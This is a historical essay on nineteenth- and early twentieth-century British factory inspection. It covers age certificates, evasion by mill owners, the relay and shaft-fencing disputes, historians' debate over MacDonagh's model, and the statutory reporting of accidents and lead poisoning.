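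The surgeons' figures suggest that a height rule would have separated twelve-year-olds from thirteen-year-olds poorly, because the heights of the two groups overlapped heavily. The 2,758 twelve-year-olds they measured averaged 52.2 inches, and the 4,353 thirteen-year-olds averaged 53.7. The statistical tests in *Gender bias in nineteenth-century England* imply that heights within each age had a standard deviation of about 2.2 inches. If heights followed a bell curve, about two-thirds of the children were within 2.2 inches of the average for their age, which is more than the difference between the two averages.

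If a surgeon had certified every child at least 53 inches tall as thirteen, about 35% of twelve-year-olds would have been wrongly certified and about 37% of thirteen-year-olds wrongly refused, assuming that heights at each age follow a bell curve. That cut-off is 0.38 standard deviations above the average height for twelve-year-olds and 0.34 below the average for thirteen-year-olds. The table gives the same calculation for a lower and a higher cut-off. The lower one, 51 inches, is Harrison's minimum for thirteen.

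| Minimum height for a certificate of thirteen | Twelve-year-olds wrongly passed | Thirteen-year-olds wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| 51 inches | 70% (about 1,930) | 11% (about 460) |
| 53 inches | 35% (about 970) | 37% (about 1,600) |
| 55 inches | 10% (about 270) | 72% (about 3,120) |

Raising the cut-off protects more twelve-year-olds, but it costs many more thirteen-year-olds three hours' wages a day, so no height works well for both. A surgeon measuring height could do little to stop a girl of twelve from passing as thirteen, but he could usually stop a girl of nine. Nine-year-old girls in the survey averaged 47.7 inches, and only about 6% of them would have reached Harrison's 51 inches.

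All of this assumes the recorded ages were right. Horner doubted them, because children of supposedly the same age varied so much in height. He feared that in most cases the surgeons had simply written down what the children or their parents told them. If many of the thirteen-year-olds were really younger, the true gap between the ages was wider and a height rule would have worked better than the table suggests.

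*Gender bias in nineteenth-century England* gives reasons to think that Horner worried too much about families lying about their children's ages. The spread of heights was, if anything, slightly narrower than among modern children, so what he took for evidence of lying was largely normal variation. The study also compares his figures with 1,409 measurements that Harrison made in Preston in 1834, when children could work twelve hours a day from the age of eleven. By the time of Horner's survey, the minimum age for those hours had risen to thirteen. If many families had been passing off younger children as thirteen, Horner's thirteen-year-olds should have been unusually short, but the boys' heights were similar in the two surveys. Horner's girls were shorter than Harrison's, but they were already shorter at eleven, which does not fit lying about turning thirteen. Some families may still have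 lied, but probably too few to distort the averages badly.

### From a visit to evidence

Horner's report to Russell of 8 January 1839, in *Inspectors of Factories*, describes a visit to a mill near Bury on 23 November. He noticed a girl who looked very young for the age of thirteen given on her certificate, and learned that she had been working twelve hours a day for more than two years. Her father, a spinner who employed her as his piecer, admitted when Horner questioned him that she was between eleven and twelve.

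Horner then called for her certificate, which was dated 17 August 1836. She had therefore been little more than nine when a surgeon certified her as thirteen. The surgeon recognised his signature but could not explain it after so long. Horner thought him respectable, concluded that someone had obtained the certificate by fraud, and believed that the owner had not known. The girl's appearance had raised the suspicion, her father had admitted her age, and the certificate showed how long the deception had lasted.

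The report was useful to the government because Horner described more than the one girl's case. He wrote that his officers had found more forged and altered baptismal certificates that quarter than in any earlier period. He blamed parents and spinners as much as owners, and expected little improvement until Parliament changed the law. He added sarcastically that the girl's father had probably signed petitions on behalf of overworked factory children.

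In 1836 an inspector investigated working hours at a firm called Taylor, Ibbotson & Co., according to a letter in The National Archives' *Extract from a Factory Inspectors report*. Several boys said they had started work at six on the morning of Friday 27 May and finished 34 hours later, at four on Saturday afternoon, stopping only for meals and for an hour at midnight. The inspector thought this scarcely possible, so he put the same questions to every boy, and each gave the same answers. He then went to look at the time book in the presence of one of the masters and a certifying surgeon. In 1832 opponents had dismissed similar stories as the work of coached witnesses, but this time an official had questioned the boys soon after the events, with the mill's own records at hand.

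### Warnings and frightened witnesses

Horner had to explain why nobody had found the Bury girl earlier. He supposed that she had been absent or hidden during previous visits, since news of an inspector's arrival spread quickly and guilty owners took "all means to escape detection". Section 35 of the Act made concealment easier. It required people to bring complaints at or before the inspector's next visit, "duly notified", so owners could expect advance notice of some visits.

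Mill owners who had warning of an inspection could hide children they employed illegally. On 4 May 1849, Horner and his sub-inspector, Jones, were approaching a mill at Earby when they saw one of the owners, a Bracewell, running from his house to the mill. They found nothing wrong inside, and an inspector who relied on that visit alone would have listed the mill as obeying the law. A few days later, someone wrote anonymously to tell Horner that Bracewell had put the under-age children in the privies. Jones returned with a police superintendent, finished his ordinary inspection and had the privies searched. They found thirteen illegally employed children inside, according to Horner's report in Spartacus Educational.

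The letter-writer had good reason to leave out his name. Section 35 required anyone who planned to complain to give the accused owner written notice within fourteen days of the offence. A worker therefore had to identify himself to his employer before any official had helped him. The inspector could compel workers to testify but could not protect their jobs afterwards. Martin adds that some magistrates ignored blatant intimidation of witnesses who depended on the accused for a living.

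Horner met workers' representatives on his tours and encouraged his assistants to listen to them too. Without those contacts, the inspectors would have heard mainly from owners. But in 1844 the home secretary, Sir James Graham, warned that any communication with the workers' Short-Time Committees, which campaigned for shorter hours, would harm the public service.

Good evidence did not always secure a conviction. In May 1840 Horner prosecuted the Ashworths, prominent Bolton mill owners, for employing a child under thirteen, and produced a letter in which Henry Ashworth admitted it. Cawood recounts that the magistrates agreed that the offence was proved but acquitted the firm because it had not acted wilfully or with gross negligence. They fined the child's father twenty shillings instead.

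### Corruption and laxity in the Factory Office

An inspector received £1,000 a year and at first paid his travelling costs out of it. All four inspectors routinely dined and stayed with mill owners, and sometimes borrowed their carriages. This saved money and gave them a chance to persuade owners informally, but many workers took it as proof that the inspectors were on the owners' side.

Several of the assistants were dishonest or idle. Many probably owed their posts to the home secretary's patronage rather than to an inspector's choice. John Heathcote was slow to account for fines he had collected, and Charles Trimmer appeared to be pocketing some. Daniel Webster, notorious for favouritism, had twice obtained a transfer before he came under Horner in 1839. Within a year the authorities found that he had taken money from mill owners. His replacement did no work, then claimed two weeks' wages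 when he was dismissed.

In August 1837 Horner instructed his superintendents never to accept any part of a fine, and to let people know that they had no personal interest in a prosecution. He had to warn them because the Act allowed a court to give half of any fine to the person who brought the case. An officer who took this share would have had a motive to invent offences, and an owner could have used that to discredit even honest evidence. Horner also pressed for proper expenses for the superintendents, which Graham granted in 1844. Adequate pay made it easier to demand that they take no money from anyone else.

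The most senior inspector suspected of misconduct was James Stuart, who took over Scotland in 1836. Martin calls him "lax and possibly corrupt", and Cawood reports frequent suggestions that he was open to bribery or social influence. The evidence of laxity is much stronger than the evidence of bribery. Stuart preferred informal protests to prosecution, asked home secretaries to reduce penalties that his colleagues had won, and publicly defended mill owners who worked children in relays. He also had a long feud with Horner, whose side of the story has survived better. Whatever Stuart's motives, his reluctance to prosecute makes the Scottish records harder to interpret, because a low number of prosecutions could mean either that the mills obeyed the law or that he chose not to take them to court.

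## From inspectors' reports to amended law, 1833 to 1856

Within a few years of their appointment, the inspectors knew that parts of the Act of 1833 did not work. They could fill some gaps with their own rules, but only Parliament could change the Act. How long a correction took therefore depended on how their evidence reached ministers and MPs, and on who then opposed them. Three of the defects they dealt with are easy to date: unreliable age certificates, staggered working hours and unfenced shafts.

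### How inspectors pressed for changes

The inspectors influenced Parliament mainly through their regular reports. From 1836 to 1844 they reported to the home secretary every quarter, according to *A History of Factory Legislation*, and the reports appeared in print every half-year. When a member asked in 1856 what the inspectors thought of a pending bill, the home secretary replied that their reports always went before Parliament soon after he received them, Hansard records. Members who had never entered a mill could read what the inspectors had found and which clauses they wanted changed.

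Besides writing reports, Horner sent draft bills to the home secretary, whether or not anyone had asked for them, and joined deputations of masters, workers and politicians, according to Martin. He and his colleagues also briefed the members who campaigned for factory laws. Home secretaries planning legislation normally consulted him before the other inspectors.

The Home Office had an early rule against using official reports to argue about controversial issues. Horner persistently broke it, and officials often made him revise his reports. In February 1856 he refused to revise one that said certain magistrates and manufacturers were deliberately flouting the intention of the law on accidents. Because of such revisions, the printed reports may be milder than the inspectors' first drafts, particularly about magistrates. Even so, an employers' association complained in 1855 that inspectors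 had the "unusual liberty" of reporting to Parliament and used it to insult manufacturers as a class.

### Age certificates and registers

The Act of 1833 left the choice of surgeon open, so inspectors received certificates from dentists and even cow-doctors. Some reputable medical men were also too willing to please the mill owners. Rickards, the first inspector for the Manchester district, chose certain surgeons and accepted certificates only from them. In 1834 Lord Melbourne, the home secretary, refused to support this use of an inspector's authority. The government later gave way, and the other inspectors copied the system.

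Better surgeons could not prevent one common fraud, in which parents sent an older child to the doctor and a younger one to the mill with the certificate. Hutchins and Harrison mention a Glasgow boy who visited one doctor after another and sold his certificates for a shilling or two. The Manchester inspector advised his surgeons to keep duplicate certificates and occasionally compare them with the children at work.

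Parliament needed several attempts to put such safeguards into law. A bill of 1839 would have given the inspectors' superintendents more power. According to Hansard, its sponsor told the Commons that this had alarmed many mill owners, but that many others already allowed superintendents these powers. In 1843 Sir James Graham, the home secretary, introduced a bill that would also have provided schools for factory children. Dissenters, the Protestants outside the Church of England, defeated it because it gave the Church too much control over the schools, and this delayed the repair of the age certificates by another year.

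The *Factories Act 1844*, passed on 6 June, gave legal force to the inspectors' choice of surgeons, subject to appeal to the home secretary. A certificate from any other doctor needed a magistrate's countersignature, and the magistrate had to see the child and have proof of the child's identity. Employers had to register each worker's name and first day before the work began. These rules dealt with the frauds that inspectors had reported, but they came ten years after Rickards's dispute with Melbourne. Rickards's improvised system had already dealt with some of these frauds.

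Parliament also made children's hours easier to check. Horner had told a select committee in 1840 that he could hardly verify the hours of children who worked at different times each day. He recommended two sets of children, one working before dinner and the other after it. The 1844 Act adopted this half-time system and limited children to six and a half hours a day. The later inspector R. W. Cooke-Taylor explains in Spartacus Educational's *1844 Factory Act* that no child could work both morning and afternoon on the same day, except under an alternative of ten hours every other day. An inspector who saw the same child at work at nine and at three no longer had to add up the child's hours. In return, owners could employ children from the age of eight instead of nine.

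### What the inspectors gave up in 1844

The inspectors lost their power to try cases, and their power to make binding rules passed to the home secretary. Hutchins and Harrison thought that acting as magistrates had hampered the inspectors in their proper work, and Martin notes that the inspectors themselves asked for some of these reductions. Horner came to regret losing the judicial role.

The inspectors gained much greater powers to investigate. Their sub-inspectors could now enter the workrooms whenever anyone was working there and question the people they found. Anyone opening a factory had to notify the inspectors' new London office within a month. The time limit for bringing a complaint rose from fourteen days after an offence to two months. Two magistrates had to hear each complaint, and neither could be a mill owner or an owner's father, son or brother.

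Parliament also raised the fines, because employers had often found it cheaper to overwork children and pay the fine than to obey the law. People around Rochdale called the usual fine the "sovereign remedy", a pun on the sovereign, a gold coin worth a pound. Employers now had to report accidents and display a summary of the Act with the inspector's name and address. Women received the same protection as "young persons", workers aged thirteen to seventeen. In 1843 the inspectors had reported women working from five in the morning until half past eight at night.

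Inspectors missed their power to make rules most when the wording of the Act was unclear. Rickards had dealt with bad certificates by choosing his own surgeons, a practice the government eventually accepted. After 1844 an inspector could only issue a circular giving his opinion of the law and try to persuade the magistrates. If they disagreed, he needed a higher court's ruling or another Act. The disputes over relays and fencing went through all these stages.

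### Relays

The Act of 1833 allowed young persons to work twelve hours at any time between 5.30 in the morning and 8.30 at night. After twelve hours of work and an hour and a half for meals, another hour and a half remained in which an owner could send them out and bring them back. In a relay system, he did this at different times for different workers so that the machines never stopped. An inspector who asked about a missing worker might be told that she was at dinner or resting, and he had no way to check her total hours.

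The inspectors did not recognise the problem immediately. Howell, one of them, later admitted he had expected the limit on young persons' hours to limit how long the engine ran as well. In 1837 Horner favoured relays of children and opposed a legally fixed working day, but he had changed his mind by the early 1840s. He told the select committee of 1840 that he estimated nine-tenths of mills probably kept to the twelve-hour limit, but that irregular hours were very difficult to check. He proposed that everyone under eighteen should be out of the mill within thirteen and a half hours of the first of them starting work.

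Parliament adopted a version of this in 1844. Section 26 required everyone's hours to be counted from the time the first child or young person began work in the morning. Women and young persons also had to take their meals together, and a public clock approved by the inspector set the time. These rules worked reasonably well for three years.

The next Act, passed in 1847, upset the arrangement. It reduced the hours of women and young persons to eleven a day, and then to ten from May 1848. The change owed much more to the ten-hours campaign than to the inspectors. A trade slump also helped, because many mills could not find even ten hours' work a day. But the Act kept the fifteen-hour period, so an owner now had three and a half spare hours in which to move people in and out, more than twice as many as before. Cooke-Taylor, quoted in Spartacus Educational's *1850 Factory Act*, called the failure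 to fix the working period a "fatal defect" in the law of 1844.

In 1849 Horner reported relays at 114 mills in his district. Most of these mills ran from six in the morning to half past seven at night, and some ran for the full fifteen hours. A man who visited a mill near Stalybridge told Lord Ashley that 335 women and young persons worked in relays there. The mill sent them out in all weathers for an hour or two at a time, although some lived two miles away. Their ten hours of work were spread over most of the day.

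The government's law officers agreed with the inspectors that relays were illegal, but many magistrates would not convict. According to Hansard, Ashley later told the Commons that magistrates in Bradford and Manchester took different views. Hutchins and Harrison add that employers often sat on the bench, despite the 1844 ban. After one bench dismissed a case three times, Horner reported that he could no longer prevent relays anywhere in its division.

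Owners also petitioned the home secretary, Sir George Grey. On 5 August 1848 he advised the inspectors not to prosecute over relays unless they had reason to think someone had worked too long. The English inspectors replied that he had no power to suspend the law and continued to prosecute, but Stuart, in Scotland, would not join them. Horner faced complaints from both sides, because owners who obeyed the law said they could not compete with those who ran their machines longer.

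Horner took a test case, Ryder v Mills, to the Court of Exchequer. In February 1850 Baron Parke ruled that the wording of the Act was not strict enough to ban relays, although the court "strongly conjectured" that Parliament had meant to ban them. On 12 February, according to Hansard, Ashley asked Grey what the government would do. Grey had received a transcript of the judgment only as he entered the House.

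Ashley brought in a bill to restore the original intention, but lawyers concluded that no single clause could do it. Grey proposed that women and young persons should work only between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., or 7 a.m. and 7 p.m., with an hour and a half for meals, and stop at 2 p.m. on Saturdays. This lengthened the working week from fifty-eight hours to sixty. In a speech quoted in Hansard, he argued that workers would gain free evenings and Saturday afternoons. Ashley accepted the compromise, and some of the more determined reformers called him a traitor. The Act passed in August 1850, six months after the court's ruling.

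A woman could no longer legally work at seven in the evening in a mill that had opened at six in the morning, however long she had rested in between. Horner considered this the essential change. He had concluded that no practical system of inspection could prevent overwork if the law allowed relays, and a Manchester mill manager had told him that owners could have defied twenty inspectors.

The Act of 1850 left out children. Ashley tried twice to include them and lost by thirty votes and then by one. Opponents suspected that he really wanted to limit the hours of men, who could not run the machines without young helpers. That same year the inspectors found 257 mills using 3,742 children to assist men after the women and young persons had gone home. In 1853 an Act promoted by Lord Palmerston gave children the same working period as women and young persons.

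After the Acts of 1850 and 1853 made large frauds easy to see, some owners turned to small ones, which the inspectors called "nibbling". By starting the engine a few minutes early, stopping it a few minutes late and shortening meals, they could gain an extra month's work a year. These small frauds were still almost impossible to prove. A lookout warned the owners when an inspector was coming. The law presumed that anyone in a working factory was employed there, but Horner complained that an owner could easily rebut this by stopping the engine in time.

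### The fencing of shafts

A mill's engine turned long shafts, many of them close to the ceiling. Drums on the shafts drove straps that turned the machines below. A strap that slipped could coil around the shaft and drag a worker up with it. Shafts also caught people who were oiling them or whitewashing the ceiling.

The royal commission of 1833 recommended that inspectors should be able to order fencing, but the Act of that year left out this power. John Cobbett, an MP for Oldham who supported the ten-hours campaign, described what followed in a debate reported in Hansard's *Factories Bill*. After a select committee took up the question in 1841, the home secretary asked the inspectors to investigate. They questioned more than a hundred mill owners, managers, surgeons, machine-makers and workers. Every witness wanted boxes around upright shafts, and around horizontal ones less than six or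 seven feet from the floor.

The Act of 1844 went further than these witnesses had asked. It required owners to fence all shafts and other mill-gearing securely, whatever the height. The owners protested that high shafts were harmless, and for nine years the inspectors did not enforce this requirement. Serious accidents continued, and Palmerston, now home secretary, told the inspectors that their own neglect had caused many of them. In January 1854 the inspectors issued a circular announcing that they would require fencing at every height. Two months later a deputation of owners persuaded Palmerston to suspend it. A vaguer circular replaced it, and in January 1855 a third again required secure fencing for all horizontal shafts, but did not explain what counted as secure above seven feet.

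*Fencing with Humanity*, an 1855 article in Charles Dickens's weekly *Household Words*, cited the inspectors' figures of more than 2,000 factory accidents in six months and 21 people killed by machinery. It said that all but about a hundred of the accidents were of a kind the law required owners to prevent. But the total does not separate accidents involving high shafts from those involving other machinery, so it cannot show how dangerous the shafts were. Colonel John Wilson Patten, who had moved for the royal commission in 1833 and now spoke for the owners, believed that the machines were a thousand times more dangerous than the shafts, but he gave no figures to support this.

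In response to the circulars, employers set up an association in Manchester to change the factory laws. Members paid a subscription of a shilling for each horsepower of their machinery. In April 1855 the local branches merged into the National Association of Factory Occupiers, which Dickens called the "Association for the Mangling of Operatives". Officially, it did not aim to lengthen hours or abolish inspection. Hutchins and Harrison thought its real aim was to repeal the Factory Acts, and some of its leaders said Parliament should never have passed them. The owners also asked Grey, who was home secretary again, to dismiss Horner.

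The courts then ruled in the inspectors' favour, but the ruling helped their opponents. In a case over an accident, two judges disagreed about whether a shaft more than seven feet above the floor needed fencing. Lord Campbell, in the Court of Queen's Bench, ruled that owners must obey the Act literally. Patten argued that this was impossible because one mill in Preston had several miles of shafting.

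Patten also complained that the inspectors contradicted one another and themselves. In January 1855 Horner had warned owners that hooks to keep straps from coiling around a shaft were not enough on their own. In March 1856 a joint circular accepted them for shafts above seven feet. Patten was right that this was confusing, and for high shafts the law as written was now stricter than the inspectors' demands.

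Patten's bill, introduced in the Commons on 29 February 1856, sent disputes about gearing to arbitration, as already happened with disputes about machinery. Cobbett led the opposition. In 1852 the Court of Exchequer had ruled in Coe v Platt that the duty to fence protected all workers, and Cobbett wanted men to keep that protection. Hansard records that on 22 May he lost a vote to stop the bill, by 207 to 50, and another to make it cover "any" person, by 169 to 33. Patten did agree to add women to the clause protecting children and young persons.

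The bill required fencing only where these groups were liable to come near the gearing in their "ordinary occupation". Cobbett objected that people were often hurt while carrying out a special order, and proposed "in the course of their duty" instead. The committee rejected this too. It also refused to require strap-hooks, although a leading Leeds manufacturer had suggested them in 1841 and one member thought three-quarters of owners were already fitting them.

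Supporters of the bill had some evidence that arbitration was fair. According to Hansard, one told the Lords on 19 June that it had been used for machinery only seventeen times, and that fourteen of the decisions had gone against the manufacturer. The bill also allowed penalties for ignoring an order about gearing. Horner expected the arbitrators to be biased, because they would be engineers who depended on mill owners for business. The fourteen decisions are evidence against this, though the inspectors may have taken up only their strongest cases. His better objection was that engineers, though they understood how a shaft worked, knew less about how it caught someone than people who spent all day in a mill.

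In January 1857 the inspectors reported that the new Act protected the workers who knew the dangers best. The Act had withdrawn protection from those sent to do an unfamiliar job near a shaft, as Cobbett had predicted. The inspectors then decided not to issue any notices that could lead to arbitration, which in practice left the high shafts unregulated.

Martin calls the inspectors' long campaign for compulsory fencing "mainly successful". That is reasonable for the period up to 1844, when they helped to obtain the first general duty to fence. Much of that duty survived in 1856, but the inspectors lost on high shafts. The historian P. W. J. Bartrip studied the dispute separately, and his work suggests that the inspectorate was much less successful. The events of 1854 to 1857 support him.

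### How long the repairs took

| Defect | First clear report | Repair | Correction lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable age certificates | 1834 | Act of 1844 | 10 years |
| Relays of young persons | 1840 | Act of 1850, after a failed repair in 1844 | 10 years |
| Irregular hours of children | 1840 | Act of 1853, after a partial repair in 1844 | 13 years |
| Unfenced shafts and gearing | 1833, by the royal commission | Act of 1844, narrowed in 1856 | 11 years to a law; high shafts still unrepaired |

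These delays are only a little shorter than the one comparable delay before 1833. In 1819 a Lords committee documented that the unpaid visitors had stopped doing their job, and Parliament replaced them fourteen years later. There are too few cases to show whether the inspectors account for the difference.

Parliament closed the relay loophole for women and young persons six months after the ruling in Ryder v Mills, because nobody could still claim that the existing law was good enough. The inspectors had already shown why a fixed working period was the only rule they could enforce. But well-organised employers could also get a law changed quickly. They first complained to Palmerston about the fencing order in March 1854 and had their own Act a little over two years later.

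### MacDonagh's model and its critics

Historians have long disagreed about what drove such changes. MacDonagh (1958), in *The Nineteenth-Century Revolution in Government*, proposed a general model, based largely on his research into the regulation of emigrant ships. It has five stages:

1. The exposure of some evil makes people demand a remedy, and Parliament passes an Act, usually after interested parties have weakened it.
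2. The Act fails, and the government appoints special officers to enforce it.
3. The officers discover the faults in the law through their daily work, and press for new powers and central supervision.
4. They and their superiors stop expecting any single Act to solve the problem, and set about closing loopholes one by one.
5. The officers obtain wide discretion, make detailed rules themselves and use research and experiment to prevent harm.

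No one needs to plan this process. Each step follows from the failure of the last, so political theory plays little part in the model. MacDonagh called the appointment of inspectors a step of "immense, if unforeseen, consequences".

Parris (1960), replying to MacDonagh, agreed that inspectors, once appointed, played a leading part in legislation and in extending their own powers. But he thought MacDonagh had overlooked the influence of ideas, especially Jeremy Bentham's, on people who might not have been aware of it. Jennifer Hart criticized MacDonagh more sharply in the journal *Past and Present* in the 1960s. She accused him and several other historians of belittling the role of individuals and ideas, and of crediting blind historical forces with reform, much of which Bentham's followers had deliberately planned.

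Bartrip (1982), in *British Government Inspection, 1832–1875*, questioned the great influence that MacDonagh and Parris had both attributed to inspectors. The fencing dispute was one of his main examples.

The history of relays fits MacDonagh's third and fourth stages well. Horner opposed a fixed working day in 1837 on economic grounds, then came to support it after several years of trying to enforce the alternative. He did not get the idea from Bentham's or anyone else's theory. The age certificates also fit, since the safeguards of 1844 matched the frauds inspectors had found in the mills.

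Parris's argument about unconscious influence is harder to test, because almost any useful reform can be described as Benthamite. Horner justified the factory laws by their usefulness, arguing that healthy, educated workers would make the country richer, and Martin places him firmly among the utilitarians. That helps to explain why he thought the state should intervene, but not why he chose a working day from six o'clock to six o'clock over relays. Hart's case for deliberate planning is strongest for 1833, when Chadwick helped to design the inspectorate, and much weaker for the amendments that followed.

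MacDonagh's model accounts less well for politics. The Ten Hours Act came from a mass campaign, and it reopened a loophole that the inspectors had largely closed. Law-abiding manufacturers petitioned against relays because relays gave their competitors an advantage, whereas nearly all the organised employers opposed the inspectors on fencing. The inspectors had good evidence in both disputes, but they did much better on relays, where workers and some owners wanted the same change.

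MacDonagh's fifth stage hardly fits the factories. The inspectors of 1833 began with the power to make rules and lost it eleven years later, whereas the officers in MacDonagh's model gain such powers at the end. In 1856 Parliament also removed part of a protection it had granted, on the advice of employers and against the advice of its own inspectors.

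## Compulsory notice of accidents and industrial disease

An inspector visiting a mill could see an under-age child at work, but he was seldom there when a strap pulled someone onto a shaft, so he relied on others to tell him about accidents. From 1844 employers had to report accidents, and from 1896 employers and doctors had to report a few diseases. The resulting counts missed a great deal, because some employers illegally failed to report and the law did not cover every kind of harm.

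### Which accidents counted

Section 22 of the Act of 1844, as Eves describes it, required notice of any accident that kept the injured person from returning to work by nine o'clock the next morning. The notice went to the certifying surgeon, who investigated the cause and reported to the inspector. Under section 24, the home secretary could also authorise an inspector to sue for damages on behalf of someone injured by machinery, and inspectors won many of these cases.

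Accident reports also gave the inspectors figures to support their arguments. Eves reports that overhead shafts caused 128 serious accidents, 35 of them fatal, in the three years before the fencing circular of 1854.

Parliament repeatedly changed which injuries employers had to report. In 1867 it excused iron mills and blast furnaces from reporting an injury unless it kept the worker away for 48 hours. The *Factory and Workshop Act 1878* extended the 48-hour test to all factories and workshops, but limited reports of non-fatal injuries to those with certain causes, such as powered machinery, molten metal and explosions. Employers no longer had to report a worker's fall on the mill stairs, even if he broke a leg, unless he died. For accidents that still had to be reported, the employer had to write "forthwith" to both the inspector and the surgeon, or face a fine of up to £5. The surgeon had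 to go to the factory as soon as possible, and could enter any room to which the injured person had been taken. He had to send his report within 24 hours and received a fee of three to ten shillings.

The *Notice of Accidents Act 1894* created a similar duty for railways, canals, tunnels and some other works, and allowed up to six days to report a non-fatal accident. The fine was only forty shillings and applied only to wilful default. But the Board of Trade, which received these notices, could order a public investigation of a serious accident, with power to summon witnesses and examine them on oath. The *Notice of Accidents Act 1906* again replaced the reporting threshold for factories and doubled the maximum fine set in 1878 to £10.

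| Act | Injuries covered, apart from deaths | Notice sent to |
|---|---|---|
| 1844 | Any that kept the worker away past nine the next morning | Certifying surgeon |
| 1878 | Those from machinery, hot or molten material, explosions or escaping gas, if the worker could not return within 48 hours | Inspector and certifying surgeon |
| 1894, railways and similar works | Any that prevented five hours' ordinary work on one of the next three working days | Board of Trade |
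| 1906, factories and workshops | Those from machinery and similar causes, after one whole day's absence; most others, after more than seven days | Inspector, and for machinery and similar causes also the surgeon |

If a machine crushed a spinner's finger on Monday afternoon and he returned to work on Wednesday morning, his employer had to report the accident under the Acts of 1844 and 1906, but not under the Act of 1878. Totals of reported accidents for the 1850s and 1880s are therefore not comparable, even if every employer obeyed the law. Lawmakers face the same choice of reporting threshold for AI incidents.

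The Act of 1906 also let the home secretary require notice of dangerous events that had hurt nobody, such as explosions, fires, collapsing buildings and failures of machinery. An inspector who heard of one could act before a similar event killed someone.

Inspectors knew that employers did not report everything. *Annotations*, a column in the medical weekly *The Hospital* for July 1896, quotes one who wanted hospital surgeons, and even general practitioners, to report every factory accident they treated. He expected this to produce "a more complete return of accidents". The column opposed the idea, accepting that doctors should report infectious diseases for the public good but not that this duty should extend to factory accidents.

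### Disease notices and the first medical inspector

In 1831 Charles Thackrah, a Leeds doctor, described lead poisoning among house painters. For the next sixty years officials learned about lead poisoning mainly indirectly. Poor Law guardians complained about the number of women from the white lead works who were entering their infirmaries and claiming relief. The chief inspector then held an inquiry, and in 1883 Parliament required these works to obtain a certificate before starting production. But the country still had only a vague idea of the damage across all the trades that used lead, according to *Industrial Lead Poisoning* (1908), another article in *The Hospital*.

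An Act of 1895 required doctors to notify the chief inspector if they believed a patient had contracted anthrax or lead, phosphorus or arsenic poisoning in a factory or workshop. The employer had to send a separate notice to the district inspector and the certifying surgeon. In 1898 the chief inspector, Arthur Whitelegge, appointed Thomas Legge as the first medical inspector of factories.

Legge explained in *Industrial Lead Poisoning* (1901) that each notice led to an inquiry into whether the workplace had broken existing rules and whether the patient had been careless. Repeated notices from one trade, he wrote, could lead to special rules for the whole trade.

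Lead poisoning was hard to count because it had no agreed definition. Its early signs included common complaints such as headaches, anaemia, rheumatism and stomach pain, and some of the people reported as cases had not missed a day's work. A certifying surgeon usually examined the patient a day or two after the notice. The surgeon could not confirm the diagnosis in 10% to 15% of cases, but Legge left nearly all of these in the total.

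A correspondent of *The Times* complained in 1898 that doctors in the pottery towns had "lead upon the brain", while the chief inspector feared that the true numbers were much larger than the official ones, according to *The "Times" on Lead Poisoning*. Both could have been right, because doctors in the potteries expected to see lead poisoning, while most practitioners elsewhere did not see a case from one year to the next. Many did not know that they had to report it, according to *Industrial Lead Poisoning* (1900). Most house painters fell outside the Factory Acts, so the returns left them out.

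Legge thought that a bare total conveyed "hardly any useful information", and his analysis of 1,130 lead poisoning cases from 1899 supports this. About half were slight. Of the 340 men from white lead works, 79 were severely ill, compared with 21 of the 39 file-cutters, who beat out files on a block of lead. Most of the white lead patients had worked with lead for less than five years, while all the file-cutters had done so for longer. Legge suspected that a slow onset made workers indifferent to the damage, whereas a sharp attack of colic drove some to find another job.

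The notices also showed what happened after the authorities barred women from the dangerous processes in white lead works in June 1898 and men took their places. In the Newcastle district, doctors had reported 19 cases among men and 66 among women in the previous six months. In the next six, they reported 82 among men and 12 among women. The rule protected the women, but total cases rose from 85 to 94 because the work was as dangerous as before.

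Inspectors could also use the notices to find people to interview. Two of the first women inspectors, Mary Paterson and Lucy Deane, asked 77 married women whom doctors had reported for lead poisoning about their pregnancies. The women had had 90 miscarriages and 21 stillbirths, and 40 of their 101 children born alive had died. These women were ill enough for a doctor to report them, but a certifying surgeon at Stoke questioned 239 women who worked with lead, whether or not anyone had reported them as poisoned. Miscarriages made up 7% of their pregnancies before they started the work and 12% afterwards, a marked increase but far below the 42% among the notified women.

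Members of Parliament began to cite the returns. Hansard records that in February 1898 the home secretary told the Commons of 37 cases the previous year among boys under eighteen, two of them fatal, but would not say what he planned to do. That August new rules raised the minimum age for dangerous lead work to fourteen. In May 1900, according to Hansard (1900), the member for Stoke asked whether cases in the potteries had fallen since the new rules, the kind of question nobody could have answered before 1896.

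### What a rising or falling count means

Recorded factory accidents in India rose rapidly in the 1920s. The chief inspector of factories for Bengal saw the yearly increase as a measure of his department's growing efficiency. The department had more inspectors, registered more factories and enforced the law more strictly.

Deaths provided a test of his explanation because employers already reported them well. If work had become much more dangerous, deaths should have risen along with injuries. But the rate of fatal accidents hardly changed, while the number of reported lesser injuries per death rose steadily. A new compensation law also gave injured workers a reason to have their accidents recorded. Most of the increase therefore came from better reporting, although faster work and inexperienced workers may have caused some of it.

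In Britain, by contrast, the chief inspector's returns showed lead poisoning falling from 1,258 cases in 1899 to less than half that number by 1909, according to *The Week's Parliament and Publications* (1910). Hansard's *Lead Poisoning* records 207 cases in 1919 and 109 in 1939. Yet deaths from lead had not fallen by 1909. By the test used in India, this might mean that doctors had stopped reporting mild cases.

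Legge's breakdown by trade makes it unlikely that reported cases fell mainly because doctors had grown careless about sending notices. Cases fell chiefly where employers had installed fans to draw off the dust, as in white lead works and potteries. They rose somewhat in smelting and in trades using paint, where fans were difficult or impossible to fit. Careless doctors would be unlikely to neglect only the ventilated trades. Some of those who died had probably absorbed lead for years before the fans were installed, which would help to explain why deaths did not fall as well.

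*Reducing the dangers of dock work in the UK, 1899-1939* (Collender, 2023) reports that recorded deaths on British docks fell from 115 in 1899 to 69 in 1939. Collender links the improvement to detailed records and regular inspection. But the figures are hard to interpret, because most of the fall did not follow directly from the first dock regulations, which took effect in January 1905.

| Years | Average recorded deaths a year |
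|---|---|
| 1899–1904 | 131 |
| 1905–1914 | 149 |
| 1915–1919 | No figures collected |
| 1920–1929 | 94 |
| 1930–1939 | 77 |

Dock deaths peaked at 183 in 1912, seven years after the regulations began. They fell most sharply across the gap in the figures, when inspectors were neglecting the docks because of the war. An inspector attributed East London's higher accident figures in 1914 partly to better notification and partly to busier trade. Better notification can explain a rise in minor injuries more easily than a rise in deaths, which were hard to hide. The long decline in deaths is probably real, but without the number of dockers or the amount of cargo, we cannot tell from the totals how far the risk to each man fell.

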